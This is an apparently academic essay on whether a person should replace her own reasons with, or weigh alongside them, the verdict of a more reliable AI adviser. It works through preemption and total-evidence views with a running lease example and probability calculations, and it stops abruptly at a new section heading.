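# Epistemic Preemption and the Rationality of Deferring to a More Reliable AI Adviser

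## What does it mean to defer to a more reliable adviser?

Epistemic preemption is a thesis in social epistemology. It holds that when someone learns what a far better judge thinks about a question, that opinion should replace whatever reasons the person already had on it. On the rival total-evidence view, the person should weigh the better judge's opinion along with their other evidence, though it may count for much more. Philosophers developed both positions for human authorities, such as doctors and scientists. Anyone who consults an AI system that is right more often than they are must also choose between them.

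A tenant wants to know whether her lease lets her sublet a room. She finds a clause that allows "additional occupants" and concludes that she may. She then gives the lease to an AI system, which answers that she may not. She knows that the AI is right about such questions 95% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. She rereads the lease and finds no mistake in her own reading. What should she now believe, and how sure should she be? What weight, if any, should she give her argument from the clause, which still looks good to her?

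Some ordinary words need a fixed sense here. *Testimony* is one person telling another something, where the listener can take the telling as a reason to believe it. (An AI's output may be closer to an instrument reading, but the tenant's problem is the same either way.) *Reliability* is the share of questions of a given kind that an adviser answers correctly. The kind matters, since an AI that is right on 95% of all leases may do much worse on leases with unusual subletting clauses. A *credence* is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, so 0.5 on a yes-or-no question amounts to having no idea. A *verdict* is the answer a person settles on. Two tenants can share the verdict "no subletting" with credences of 0.6 and 0.99.

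*Deference* is adopting an adviser's answer because the adviser gave it. If the tenant asks the AI for its argument, finds a prohibition on page nine that she had overlooked, and changes her mind because of that prohibition, she has learned from the AI but has not deferred to it.

### Authorities and experts

An *epistemic authority* is someone in a substantially better position than you to get the truth in some domain. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) calls A a recognised authority for S when S correctly believes that A is in such a position. A charlatan with devoted followers is not a recognised authority for them, because their belief about him is false. A brilliant virologist is not a recognised authority for a neighbour who thinks she is a crank, although Jäger would still call her a *de facto* authority.

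The word "substantially" also matters. Jäger says that if one person is right 80% of the time and another 78%, we would not normally treat the first as an authority for the second. The gap in reliability is much larger in the tenant's case.

A person can be an expert without anyone listening to them. On the definition that Jäger takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, an expert in a domain has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than most people do, and a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. So someone can be an authority for another person without being an expert. In Michel Croce's example, a grandmother who explains to her grandchild how fish breathe is an authority for the child, though she need not be an expert on fish. Most parents are likewise authorities for their children on elementary algebra without being experts in it.

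An expert can also fail to be an authority. Jäger offers a stronger version of his definition, on which an authority must be able and prepared to help the listener reach the listener's own goals, and many experts are neither. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, draws the same distinction and adds that authority has normative force, meaning that it changes what the other person ought to believe. Someone who thinks astrology is nonsense can grant that Mystic Meg is an expert in it without being obliged to believe her horoscopes.

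A high score against professionals is therefore at most evidence that an AI adviser has expertise. Whether the adviser is an authority for a particular user also depends on that user's own record and on whether a machine can be an authority at all.

Jäger divides the subject into four questions. The *explication* question is what makes someone an epistemic authority. The *identification* question is how a person who knows less can recognise one. The *deference* question is what giving an authority's views special weight involves. The *transmission* question is what the listener gains, which may be a true belief, knowledge, or an understanding of the subject. In the tenant's case, the identification question is already settled, since she knows both success rates. She still faces the deference question, which is the main concern from here on. The other three matter here where the answer to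 it depends on them.

### Preemption and the total-evidence view

Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* shaped much of the debate. She adapted the idea of preemption from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On her formulation, an authority's belief in a claim p gives the listener a reason to believe p that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" rather than adding to them. The case for this rests on the authority's better record of getting the truth.

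Before the tenant consulted the AI, the "additional occupants" clause gave her a reason to believe that she could sublet. On this view, now that she has the AI's answer, it is the only reason she should go by on that question.

An authority's judgment can replace a person's reasons without destroying them. When four reviewers of the book asked what happens to those reasons, Zagzebski (2017) replied in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that they still exist and remain in view. They stop counting on the one question the authority has answered, but they still support other beliefs outside the scope of its authority. The tenant may still rely on the "additional occupants" clause when she wonders whether her brother can stay for the summer, as long as she has no better judge to ask about that.

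On Zagzebski's account, preempting need not be under a person's control. If she reasonably judges that the authority is more likely to be right but cannot put her own reasons aside, she is to that extent unable to be rational.

On the total-evidence view, the AI's answer is strong evidence, and the tenant should weigh it together with her own reasons, though not necessarily equally. A total-evidence theorist can give the AI's answer so much weight that the "additional occupants" clause could not change the tenant's conclusion, and still hold that she should take the clause into account.

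Opponents of preemption disagree about whether it is ever appropriate. Jäger counts Jennifer Lackey and Rico Hauswald among those who think it never is. Others, including Jäger, allow it in some circumstances, for example when the listener is completely clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. That exception does not obviously cover the tenant, because she is right 70% of the time on a two-option question, where a clueless person would be right half the time.

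### Verdict, credence and basis

"She deferred to the AI" can describe quite different changes in the tenant, and much of the disagreement is about which of them should count as deference.

The least demanding change is that she adopts the adviser's verdict. If a friend asks, she answers that subletting is not allowed, and she does not advertise the room. She can do this while privately doubting the verdict, as patients often do when they follow a doctor's advice.

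Adopting an authority's credence goes further than adopting their verdict. Popowicz, reconstructing Zagzebski's reasoning, imagines an authority whose credence in some claim is 0.78 and a listener whose own reasons point the other way. If the listener gives those reasons any weight, her credence ends up below 0.78, say at 0.65. Both still think the claim more likely true than false, but someone who acts only on credences above 0.7 would act at 0.78 but not at 0.65. The preemptionist considers the drop a loss because the authority was more likely to reach the right credence.

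If an adviser gives only an answer and no credence, the tenant can get a credence from the adviser's reliability. Suppose both options were equally likely beforehand, and the AI is right 95% of the time whichever option is true. Someone who knows only this and the AI's answer should have a credence of 0.95 in that answer, and a preemptionist would have the tenant adopt the same credence. If she also counts her own reading, her credence in the AI's answer should be somewhat lower, because the two readings conflict.

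The remaining change concerns what the belief rests on. A belief rests on a reason when the person holds it because of that reason, and a person can have a good reason without relying on it. A juror may have heard ample evidence of guilt and yet believe the defendant guilty out of prejudice. Zagzebski states her principle for outright belief. Jäger extends it to credences and splits it into two demands, that the listener adopt the authority's belief or credence and that she replace her own reasons with the single reason that the authority holds it. He suggests that the second demand can naturally be read as letting the listener keep her own reasons while no longer basing her belief on them.

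This last demand is easiest to see when the two parties agree, because when they disagree much else changes at the same time. Suppose the AI had answered that the tenant *may* sublet, as she had concluded. Her verdict would stay the same, but on the preemptionist's account she should now base it on the AI's answer instead of the clause. She should also be no more confident than the AI's answer alone would make her, although many people would take the agreement as a sign that they had read the lease well.

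So a total-evidence theorist can sincerely tell the tenant to adopt the AI's verdict. The theorist disagrees with the preemptionist about how confident the tenant should be in that verdict and what she should base her belief on.

### The running example in numbers

The arguments on both sides depend on what happens over many questions, of which the tenant's is one. In this set-up, each question has two options that are equally likely beforehand. The AI is right on 95% of the questions and the user on 70%. Their errors are independent, so the user is right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is right, and the two rates can be multiplied.

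| Outcome | Calculation | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.95 × 0.70 | 66.5% |
| Only the AI right | 0.95 × 0.30 | 28.5% |
| Only the user right | 0.05 × 0.70 | 3.5% |
| Both wrong | 0.05 × 0.30 | 1.5% |

Out of 1,000 questions, the AI gets 950 right and 50 wrong. Of the 950 the AI gets right, the user gets 665 (70%) right and misses 285. Of the 50 the AI gets wrong, the user gets 35 right and misses 15.

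With only two options, the user and the AI disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. That happens on 320 questions, with the AI right on 285 and the user right on 35. On the other 680 they agree, and on 15 of those both are wrong. The tenant's question is one of the 320, but the disagreement alone does not tell her whether she or the AI is right. If users in her position always *override* the AI, meaning that they keep their own answer against its answer, they are right on 35 questions and wrong on 285.

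The independence assumption favors the user. A badly drafted lease is likely to mislead both readers, and when errors cluster like that, the user is right on fewer of the questions the AI gets wrong, so the group of 35 shrinks. The example also assumes that every question is equally hard, which isn't true of any real set of questions.

### AI systems against strong human judges

The 95 and the 70 are stipulated, but there is now evidence that AI systems can outperform capable people on questions whose answers can be checked. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had predicted such things as the price of Brent crude oil, and the organisers scored them on how close their predictions came to the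 truth and for how long. Other AIs took second and fifth place. One man, Jeffrey Liang, built the winning bot in what he estimates was less than 150 hours.

The human entrants in the cup are not necessarily the best in the world, however, and a stricter comparison gives a closer result. In a separate series, a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

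In medicine the reported gap is much wider. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes an October 2026 study in *Science* that tested a Microsoft system on more than 300 highly unusual cases. The system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. The researchers compared them in a controlled simulation, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary practice.

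These results matter differently for different users, because an adviser's authority depends on who is listening. The best bots are roughly a professional forecaster's equals, so that pairing is close to Jäger's 80-against-78 case, where it is out of place to call the more reliable party an authority. Someone who forecasts only occasionally may be much further behind the same bots. If the simulated result carries over to practice, a generalist handling one of those 300 cases would face a wider gap than the tenant's.

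## Why might it be irrational to keep weighing your own reasons?

Under Zagzebski's principle, the tenant should stop counting a reason that still looks good to her. People do not normally disregard evidence, so the principle needs a defense. Philosophers have offered four separate ones, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others. Some of them show at most that the tenant should adopt the AI's verdict, not that she should stop counting her own reasons.

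### Raz's track-record argument

Raz, whose theory of political authority Zagzebski adapted, imagined an investor who gets a financial expert's advice on whether to sell some shares. All he knows about the expert is that she decides correctly more often than he does. If he always takes her advice, he errs exactly as often as she does. The philosopher Arnon Keren explains in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that if the investor gives his own judgment enough weight to sometimes override hers, he errs at her low rate when he follows her and at his own higher rate when he doesn't, so overall he errs more often than she does. Raz concludes that the investor can match the expert only by letting her judgment replace his completely.

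This understates how much accuracy the tenant loses by overriding the AI. She is right on 70% of all questions, but on only 35 of the 320 where she and the AI disagree, or 11%. Suppose she overrides the AI on some of those 320, picked at random because she cannot tell which ones she has right. Her results over 1,000 questions are as follows.

| Disagreements she overrides | Right where both agree | Right by following the AI | Right by overriding it | Accuracy |
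|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 665 | 285 | 0 | 95% |
| A fifth (64) | 665 | 228 | 7 | 90% |
| Half (160) | 665 | 142.5 | 17.5 | 82.5% |
| All (320) | 665 | 0 | 35 | 70% |

Overriding one disagreement in five may feel like a modest amount of independence, but it doubles her errors, from 50 to 100.

The table covers only random overrides, and critics of preemption answer that nobody recommends those. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* reports Jennifer Lackey's suggestion that a layperson could follow the authority except when she knows, or alternatively is sure, that it is wrong. If the tenant could pick out exactly the 35 questions on which she alone is right, she would get 985 out of 1,000 and beat the AI. Even with less accurate picks, she would beat it as long as more than half of the AI answers she overrides are wrong.

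Hexsel, who defends a narrow form of preemption, thinks it doesn't work to defer to an expert except when you know, or feel sure, that the expert is wrong. A layperson can rarely know this, because the expert's contrary opinion is itself a strong reason to doubt what she thought she knew. Feeling sure is no better as a guide, because laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and someone may feel sure that an expert is mistaken only because she knows so little about the subject.

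These replies are plausible for people who are much less reliable than the expert. But they are claims about how well people choose when to override the expert, which Raz's arithmetic cannot establish. A tenant who kept a record of her overrides might find that she chooses them well.

The argument has another gap, even if everyone chooses badly when to override the AI. The table counts only verdicts, and a tenant who keeps weighing her own reasons but always adopts the AI's answer gets 950 questions right, the same number as a preemptionist. So the track-record argument can show at most that she should never override the AI, which a total-evidence theorist may accept.

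### From political authority to belief

Raz developed his theory to explain why anyone should obey a government or an official. Under his *normal justification thesis*, someone has legitimate authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by acting on those reasons directly. For example, a hiker has good reason to stay off slopes that are about to avalanche. If she avoids them more reliably by obeying the park ranger's closures than by judging the snow herself, the ranger has authority over her in this matter.

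Raz thought the same holds for expert advice. McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014) quotes a later paper in which Raz writes that a person does not benefit from such advice unless she lets it pre-empt her own assessment of the evidence.

Zagzebski worked out this extension and justifies it with two theses, which Jäger sets out. The first is that you should take someone as an epistemic authority when you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to get the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out yourself. (For Zagzebski, conscientious people are those who aim at the truth.) Under the second thesis, the test is whether the belief is more likely to survive your own conscientious self-reflection if you take it from the authority than if you form it yourself. The tenant easily passes the first test, since she knows both success rates.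 She probably passes the second too, because she can expect further thought to expose more mistakes in her own readings than in the AI's.

Zagzebski then uses Raz's shares example to argue that a person gets this advantage only by letting the authority's belief replace their own reasons. Her argument has two premises, a standard for when believing on authority is justified and a claim, borrowed from Raz, that full replacement meets that standard. Keren agrees with her conclusion but thinks she overlooks differences between acting and believing in both premises.

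Keren objects to the first premise because he thinks belief differs from action. When every available action is bad, the least bad one is still the right one to choose, but he argues that the least bad way of forming a belief may not justify that belief. In his example, a confused man called Al knows that he will very likely get a certain question wrong, and that Sue, a sophomore, is only slightly less likely to get it wrong. He does better by believing Sue than by working the question out himself, which is all that Zagzebski's first thesis requires. But he is hardly justified in believing her, and if someone asks how he knows, he can't answer that his other methods were even worse. Zagzebski sees that her thesis needs a qualification for authorities who are themselves unlikely to be right, but Keren complains that she does not say what it is. He proposes that the believer must be justified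 in thinking that the authority has good reasons for her belief. An AI that is right 95% of the time is much more reliable than Sue, but the tenant still needs grounds for thinking that its answer reflects what is in the lease.

Keren makes this proposal because he thinks that epistemic authorities cannot create reasons in the way that practical ones can. A law that tells everyone to drive on the left gives people a reason to do so that they did not have before. A landlord who is entitled to ban subletting can make it wrong for the tenant to sublet just by banning it. The AI cannot make the lease ban subletting by saying that it does. If it has no good grounds for its answer, it has given the tenant a misleading reason. On Keren's account, an epistemic authority can pass on good reasons that already exist, so that they support the listener's belief as well.

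The other premise, about shares, has a problem that does not depend on any theory of reasons. Raz's investor must either sell or not sell, since putting off the decision amounts to not selling. Someone deciding what to believe can also *suspend judgment*, believing neither the claim nor its opposite. This option helps because an adviser is more likely to be wrong when the user disagrees with it. In the running example, the AI is wrong on 35 of the 320 disagreements (11%) and 15 of the 680 agreements (2%). A user who believes the AI when she agrees with it and otherwise suspends judgment will have 15 false beliefs per 1,000 questions, compared with 50 if she always follows the AI. Zagzebski's goal includes avoiding false beliefs, and completely replacing one's own judgment is not the best way to do that.

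But by suspending judgment, the user also misses out on 285 true beliefs that she could have had by following the AI. Whether suspending judgment is still better depends on how bad a false belief is compared with how good a true one is. Let a true belief score 1, a suspended judgment 0 and a false belief −*k*. Then always following the AI scores 950 − 50*k*, and suspending judgment on disagreements scores 665 − 15*k*. The second score is higher only if *k* is greater than 285/35, or about 8.1. So Keren is right that full replacement need not be the best policy, but in this example suspending judgment is better only if the user minds a false belief more than about eight times as much as she values a true one.

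Keren adds that even for the investor, always following the expert is best only under certain assumptions about payoffs, for example that wrongly selling is no worse than wrongly holding on. The tenant could lose her home if she wrongly believes that she may sublet, but would lose only some rent if she wrongly believes that she may not. She might therefore reasonably check a "yes" from the AI more carefully than a "no".

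McMyler has a more basic worry that Raz's notion of a preemptive reason may not make sense for beliefs at all. For Raz, a preemptive reason is a reason not to act for certain other reasons. Acting for a reason is itself something a person does, so there can be reasons for and against it. A reason for belief, however, bears on whether some claim is true. The question "Should the tenant believe this because of the clause?" is not about whether a claim is true, so no reason for belief could bear on it. McMyler tentatively concludes that there can be no preemptive reasons for belief of Raz's kind. If he is right, preemptionists need another account of how learning one thing can stop something else from counting as a reason.

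### Trust as lowering one's guard

Keren (2014), in *Trust and belief*, bases his defense of preemption on the nature of trust. You do not really trust a babysitter, he writes, unless you think her trustworthiness gives you a reason not to install cameras throughout the house as a precaution. He thinks all trust is like this. When you trust a speaker to tell you the truth, you risk ending up with a false belief, and an obvious precaution is to weigh what she says against your other evidence. Trusting her involves declining to take that precaution. Keren concludes that reasons for trust are themselves preemptive reasons.

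He supports this with an observation about criticism. Suppose Trevor tells you something, adds "trust me", and you believe him without considering your other evidence. Trevor can't then criticize you for not considering it, because that would amount to withdrawing his invitation to trust him. Now suppose Esther wants you to believe something and openly gives you very good evidence for it. If you form the belief on that evidence alone, she can consistently tell you that you are right but should have considered your other evidence first.

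On Keren's account, being trustworthy is not enough to make someone an authority. An expert may trust a layperson's report and still look into the matter herself without being irresponsible. Keren thinks this would be irresponsible if the report came from a genuine authority, so he describes epistemic authority as the power to give others a duty to believe something preemptively.

Jäger replies that Keren has shown at most that a listener who accepts the invitation to trust will set her own reasons aside. The preemptionist had to prove that accepting an invitation on those terms is rational, and it may not be. Jäger also argues that trust comes in degrees. Parents who phone home once during the evening still trust their babysitter, and a listener can give special weight to what a speaker says without giving up all vigilance.

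One might object that trust requires vulnerability. Jäger, in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*, suggests that this vulnerability lies in the listener's uncertainty about whether she will reach the truth by adopting the authority's view, so it does not have to come from setting her own reasons aside. If the tenant always adopts the AI's verdict, she will be wrong on 50 questions out of 1,000, whether or not she also gives her own reading some weight.

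The assumption that trust must be complete seems to be the weakest step, and the babysitter example does not establish it. The parents have a reason not to install cameras, but other reasons could outweigh it, for example if their child has a dangerous medical condition. The argument also works only if the speaker invites trust, and it is not clear that an AI system does that when it produces an answer.

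### The defeat argument

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption with a notion that epistemologists already use for other purposes. A *defeater* is a reason that removes the support another reason gave. Some defeaters outweigh the other reason, while an *undercutting* defeater shows that it is unreliable. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who sees some widgets that look red and then learns from a trustworthy colleague that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their red look is no longer evidence that they are. Looking again, or asking ten other people to look, would not help Fred. His impressions are *screened off*, meaning that once he knows about the light, they make no difference to how likely it is that the widgets are red.

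On this view, learning an authority's opinion affects a layperson's reasons in the same way that the news about the light affects Fred's impressions. Grundmann's main example is Sara, a pupil who learns of Einstein's discovery that there is not always a yes-or-no answer to whether two events happen at the same time. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But she can work out that Einstein reasons better about physics than she does, and that he very probably knew about everyday experience and gave it the right weight. If she adds her experience to his opinion, she can expect only to move away from the better judgment. Grundmann's later book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), defends preemption on this basis.

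The argument runs as follows for the tenant, combining Grundmann's version with Hexsel's reconstruction of the original.

1. The tenant has reason to believe that the AI is better than she is at finding and weighing the evidence in a lease, and no reason to believe that it missed any evidence she has.
2. So she has reason to believe that the AI's credence fits the evidence better than her own does.
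3. If she gives the clause any weight of its own after learning the AI's answer, her credence will differ from the AI's, at least slightly.
4. She would then hold a credence that she has reason to think less accurate than another one available to her, which is irrational.
5. So she should give the clause no weight of its own.

Lackey rejects the third step. She thinks a layperson could give her own evidence some weight and still always end up with the authority's credence, provided she gives the authority's opinion enough weight. Hexsel replies that this is true of verdicts but not of credences. If the clause has any weight at all, it must shift the tenant's credence at least slightly. This reply seems right, and it makes the defeat argument more ambitious than Raz's. If the defeat argument works, the total-evidence theorist is wrong even when she and the preemptionist give the same verdict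 on every question.

The move from the second step to the fourth is more doubtful. The tenant has reason to think that the AI's credence is more accurate than the one she would have reached by herself. But the total-evidence theorist wants her to adopt a third credence, which takes both the AI's answer and her own reading into account. The AI can be more accurate than the tenant and still be less accurate than the two combined, as it is in the running example. Someone who adopts the AI's credence there will be 0.95 confident in all its answers, although the AI is wrong in 11% of the cases where the tenant disagrees with it and 2% of the cases where she agrees.

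The comparison with Fred fails at the same point. Under a red light the widgets look red whatever color they are, but the tenant's reading is still some evidence of what the lease says, even after the AI has answered. It would be as useless as Fred's impressions only if she disagreed with the AI just as often when it was right as when it was wrong. In the example she disagrees with it on 30% of the questions it gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong.

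Sara fits the argument much better than the tenant does. Her everyday experience of simultaneous events would be much the same whether or not Einstein was right, so it gives her no evidence about whether he made a mistake. Many laypeople facing a physicist may be in Sara's position. But the defeat argument was supposed to cover authorities in general, so it has to assume that a layperson's judgment never contains information missing from the authority's. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, also doubt that the argument can be general. They claim that preemption is false once one adds reasonable assumptions from *reliabilism* to a formal set-up by Grundmann and his co-authors. Reliabilism is the view that the justification of a belief depends on how reliably the believer's methods lead to the truth.

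### Double counting

Grundmann lists the ways Sara could go wrong by continuing to weigh her evidence. She might weigh it badly, or use something Einstein knows is false or irrelevant. She might also count the same evidence twice, once as part of Einstein's judgment and once on its own.

Weighing your own reasons alongside a more reliable adviser's opinion can mean counting them twice. A surveyor tells a house buyer that a house is unsound, mainly because of a crack in the back wall. If the buyer then treats the crack as a further reason to worry, she ends up more worried than she should be, because the surveyor's opinion already takes it into account. Similarly, the AI has read the "additional occupants" clause, so its answer presumably already reflects how much the clause matters.

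Jäger thinks it is far from clear how to turn this into an argument for preemption. Someone who believes a claim for a certain reason may learn that an authority believes it too, partly for the same reason. She has learned that an authority finds the reason convincing, which is a different fact from the reason itself, and Jäger does not see why she could not count both.

The buyer does make a mistake, and learning that the surveyor also noticed the crack doesn't excuse it. But double counting means counting evidence that the authority has already used. The AI has used the clause, but not the fact that a reader who is right 70% of the time came to the opposite conclusion, so the tenant can take that fact into account without double counting.

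### The limits of the defeat argument

Grundmann thinks that an expert's judgment preempts a layperson's own reasons only if she has no reason to believe that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence permits several equally rational answers. He thinks laypeople typically have no such reason. Exceptions may be more common with AI advisers, since users often leave things out when they describe a problem. For example, a tenant who never showed the AI a later letter from her landlord has reason to believe that she has relevant evidence the AI lacks.

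The authority must also have better methods for the question at hand. Grundmann defines fields of expertise by their methods, not by their objects. An astronomer can predict much better than a layperson when a comet will return, but she is no better at seeing whether it is there. So if she predicts that the comet will be visible tonight and a layperson sees no comet in a clear sky, the layperson may rely on her own eyes. Likewise, a patient may reject a physician's claim, based on a brain scan, that she is not in pain, because she has better access to her own pain than the scan provides. The AI may be far better than the tenant at interpreting the word "occupants", but if it assumes that three people live in the apartment, she can check by counting them.

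Jäger sees an odd consequence in the comet case. A layperson who looks up and *does* see the comet has also used a method as good as the astronomer's, so the astronomer seems to lose her authority by being right. A defender could perhaps accept this if the astronomer loses authority only on whether the comet is visible tonight and would still be the person to ask about next month.

### Can a correct proof be defeated?

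Grundmann denies that mathematics is another exception, even though a person who has proved something seems to need nobody's permission to believe it. He thinks that if you are unsure about a complicated calculation and a mathematician tells you that the numbers need a small correction, you have a good reason to give up your result. In another of his examples, neuroscientists have discovered a pattern of brain activity that occurs when people write erroneous proofs, and they tell you that it occurred while you were writing yours. He thinks you can then no longer rely on your proof, though he doesn't suggest that it must contain a mistake.

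Grundmann, in *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, uses a similar case against the total-evidence view. Judith does a calculation flawlessly, then gets evidence that she has taken a drug that impairs her thinking, so that she has very likely miscalculated. Most people would say that she should become less confident, but according to Grundmann the total-evidence view can't explain why. The numbers she started with conclusively support her result however much evidence about drugs she adds, so weighing everything together would always favor her original answer. He argues that the only explanation is that the evidence about the drug removes the calculation from the reasons she should weigh.

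This is a strong objection to a simple version of the total-evidence view, but a total-evidence theorist can avoid it by saying that Judith's evidence includes more than the numbers. It also includes the fact that she calculated and got this result, which is poor evidence when she is probably drugged. Some philosophers reject Grundmann's verdict on such cases. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio disputes that evidence about one's own unreliability can defeat conclusive evidence, and Timothy Williamson holds that nothing can defeat knowledge.

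If Grundmann is correct, the tenant should give up her reading of the lease even if it is one of the 35 cases where she is right and the AI is wrong. He thinks a belief can be true without being rational. She has to go by what she has reason to believe, and a correct reading may look the same to her as one of the 285 she gets wrong.

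## What do total-evidence views say in reply?

Preemption requires the tenant to set the "additional occupants" clause aside whatever the AI answers, even if the clause is a good reason. Its critics think this is a mistake when the authority lacks one of the user's reasons or when the two agree. Some doubt that a person should ever stop basing a belief on a good reason she still has.

### Reasons the authority may not have

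Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Maria Bocheński about his time as a trainee pilot. His flight instructor asked him to plan a long flight, and after careful calculation Bocheński decided to pass point A at 9,500 feet and go on to point B. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, said "Nonsense!" and told him that 5,500 feet was enough and that he should fly by way of C and D. Bocheński asked why, but the instructor got into his plane and set off without answering. Bocheński followed his instructions.

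Jäger thinks the story suggests that the trainee had good reasons and that the instructor was unaware of them. Authorities don't know everything, so a layperson may have a reason that the authority has missed. She may even know that it is better than the authority's reasons. If she then replaces it with the authority's opinion, she ends up worse off.

Bocheński's story is weaker than the general point it illustrates. A trainee has good reason to obey his instructor in the air even if he privately disagrees about the route, so Bocheński's obedience is little evidence of what he should have believed. Someone who knows a route by heart may also well know something that makes a beginner's calculations irrelevant.

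Preemptionists exempt from preemption any evidence that the layperson has reason to think the authority ignored, so they don't have to claim that authorities are omniscient. But they still rely on a default assumption about what the authority has considered. Grundmann thinks that an expert has typically considered all the relevant evidence, including the layperson's, and Hexsel thinks a layperson should assume this unless she has reason to think otherwise. Jäger asks what justifies the assumption.

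In the tenant's case the default is reasonable for the words of the lease, which the AI has read, but it is too coarse when she is unsure whether the AI has seen a piece of evidence. Suppose she has a letter from her landlord that seems to permit subletting, and she can't remember whether she gave it to the AI. After the AI answers "no", she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it never saw the letter. If it did see the letter, she can leave her credence in "no" at 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. If it didn't, the letter is new evidence. Suppose such a letter is ten times as likely to exist if she may sublet as if she may not. The odds then fall to 1.9 to 1, a credence of about 0.66. Her overall credence should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.66, or about 0.92.

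On the default, she has to decide whether a one-in-ten chance is a "reason to think" that the AI ignored the letter. If it isn't, she stays at 0.95, and if it is, she may count the letter in full and go down to 0.66, but neither number is right. A preemptionist could treat the letter as partly screened off, in proportion to the chance that the AI saw it, but that position is hard to distinguish from the total-evidence view.

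Constantin and Grundmann have a separate reply for questions that a layperson can settle at least as well as the authority, such as whether a comet is visible on a clear night. They call these questions *exoteric* and place them outside the authority's domain. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose her authority even by being right. It seems that every authority would likewise lose her standing on any prediction that laypeople can check for themselves.

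The reply also has trouble with methods that are worse than the authority's but still informative. Suppose that on a hazy night a layperson would spot a comet four times out of five when it is there, and would never see one when it isn't. An astronomer predicts that the comet will be there, and such predictions are right 95% of the time, so the question is back in the astronomer's domain. The layperson looks and sees nothing. Her odds that the comet is there should fall from 19:1 to 3.8:1, a credence of 0.79. But if preemption covers her own observation, she has to stay at 0.95.

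The exemption for ignored evidence handles the comet better. The astronomer made her prediction beforehand, so it could not take account of what the layperson sees tonight, however clear or hazy the sky. She also keeps her authority if the comet appears. But with this exemption, preemption covers only reasons that the authority has already considered, which is a much weaker thesis than Zagzebski's original one.

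### When the authority agrees

Preemption applies when the AI confirms what the tenant already thought, as well as in the more widely discussed cases of disagreement. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger, 2015) argues that preemption's problems are especially acute when the two agree, and also when both lean the same way with different degrees of confidence.

Katherine Dormandy has turned the agreement case into an argument in probability theory, which Jäger sets out. Let *p* be the claim that the tenant may sublet. In situation e1, she has the AI's answer that *p*, which we can call *a*, and no other relevant reason. In situation e2, she has *a* and also a reason of her own for *p*, called *r*, such as the clause. Dormandy assumes that *a* and *r* are consistent and logically independent, so that neither settles whether the other holds, and that neither makes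 the other less likely. She then argues that

Pr(*p* | e2) > Pr(*p* | e1),

which means that *p* is more probable given both reasons than given the AI's answer alone. If so, a tenant who stops counting the clause is less confident than she is entitled to be.

Dormandy limits this claim to informed amateurs, who have done some research in a field that outsiders can partly understand. If *p* is true, it should leave traces outside the minds of experts, and an informed amateur can expect to find some of them.

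The three assumptions are not enough by themselves, however. Suppose a friend tells the tenant that she may sublet, and the friend got this from the same AI. The friend's word and the AI's answer are logically independent, since the friend could have misremembered, and each makes the other more likely. But once the tenant has the AI's answer, the friend's word adds nothing. What matters is how often *r* turns up when the AI is right compared with when it is wrong. In terms of odds,

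odds(*p* | *a* and *r*) = odds(*p* | *a*) × Pr(*r* | *p* and *a*) / Pr(*r* | not-*p* and *a*).

The tenant's reason raises the probability of *p* exactly when the last fraction is greater than 1. The friend's report is just as likely whether the AI is right or wrong, so its fraction is 1. In the running example, the user agrees with 70% of the AI's correct answers and 30% of its mistakes, so the fraction is 7/3. The odds rise from 19:1 to about 44:1, and the credence from 0.95 to 0.978. Dormandy's inequality holds here only because the example stipulates independent errors, which is a stronger assumption than logical independence.

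The charge of double counting amounts to saying that this fraction is 1, because the AI's answer already reflects the clause. That can be partly or wholly true. Suppose she still agrees with 70% of the AI's correct answers but now shares half of its mistakes. Her agreement then raises her credence only to 0.964. If she shares 70% of its mistakes, her agreement doesn't change her credence, and if she shares more, it should make her slightly less confident in the AI's answer. So whether she is double counting depends on how similar her mistakes are to the AI's, and neither side can settle that by argument alone.

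Dormandy also has an answer for cases in which the authority is known to rely on *r*. If the authority turns out to be a fraud, *r* is still true and supports *p*. A belief that rests on both reasons is therefore more stable than one that rests on the authority alone. That is a good reason to remember *r*, but it doesn't answer the double-counting objection, which is about how confident the tenant should be now. And a tenant who preempts can still go back to the clause, provided she remembers it, if she learns that the AI had read a different lease.

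In a stranger kind of agreement case, an authority's confirmation makes the tenant less sure of her belief. Suppose the landlord's letter had already made her 0.99 sure that she may sublet. The AI, which has also read the letter, agrees with her, and she lowers her credence to 0.95 because that is the AI's success rate.

A preemptionist can reply that the tenant was overconfident, since the AI knows better than she does how much such letters prove. This reply works if 0.95 is the AI's own well-founded credence about this lease, but not if it is only the AI's success rate over leases in general. Leases that come with a clear letter from the landlord are presumably easier than average, so the AI is probably right about more than 95% of them. The tenant needs to use the letter to see this, but preemption requires her to set it aside.

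### Counting only the reasons that agree

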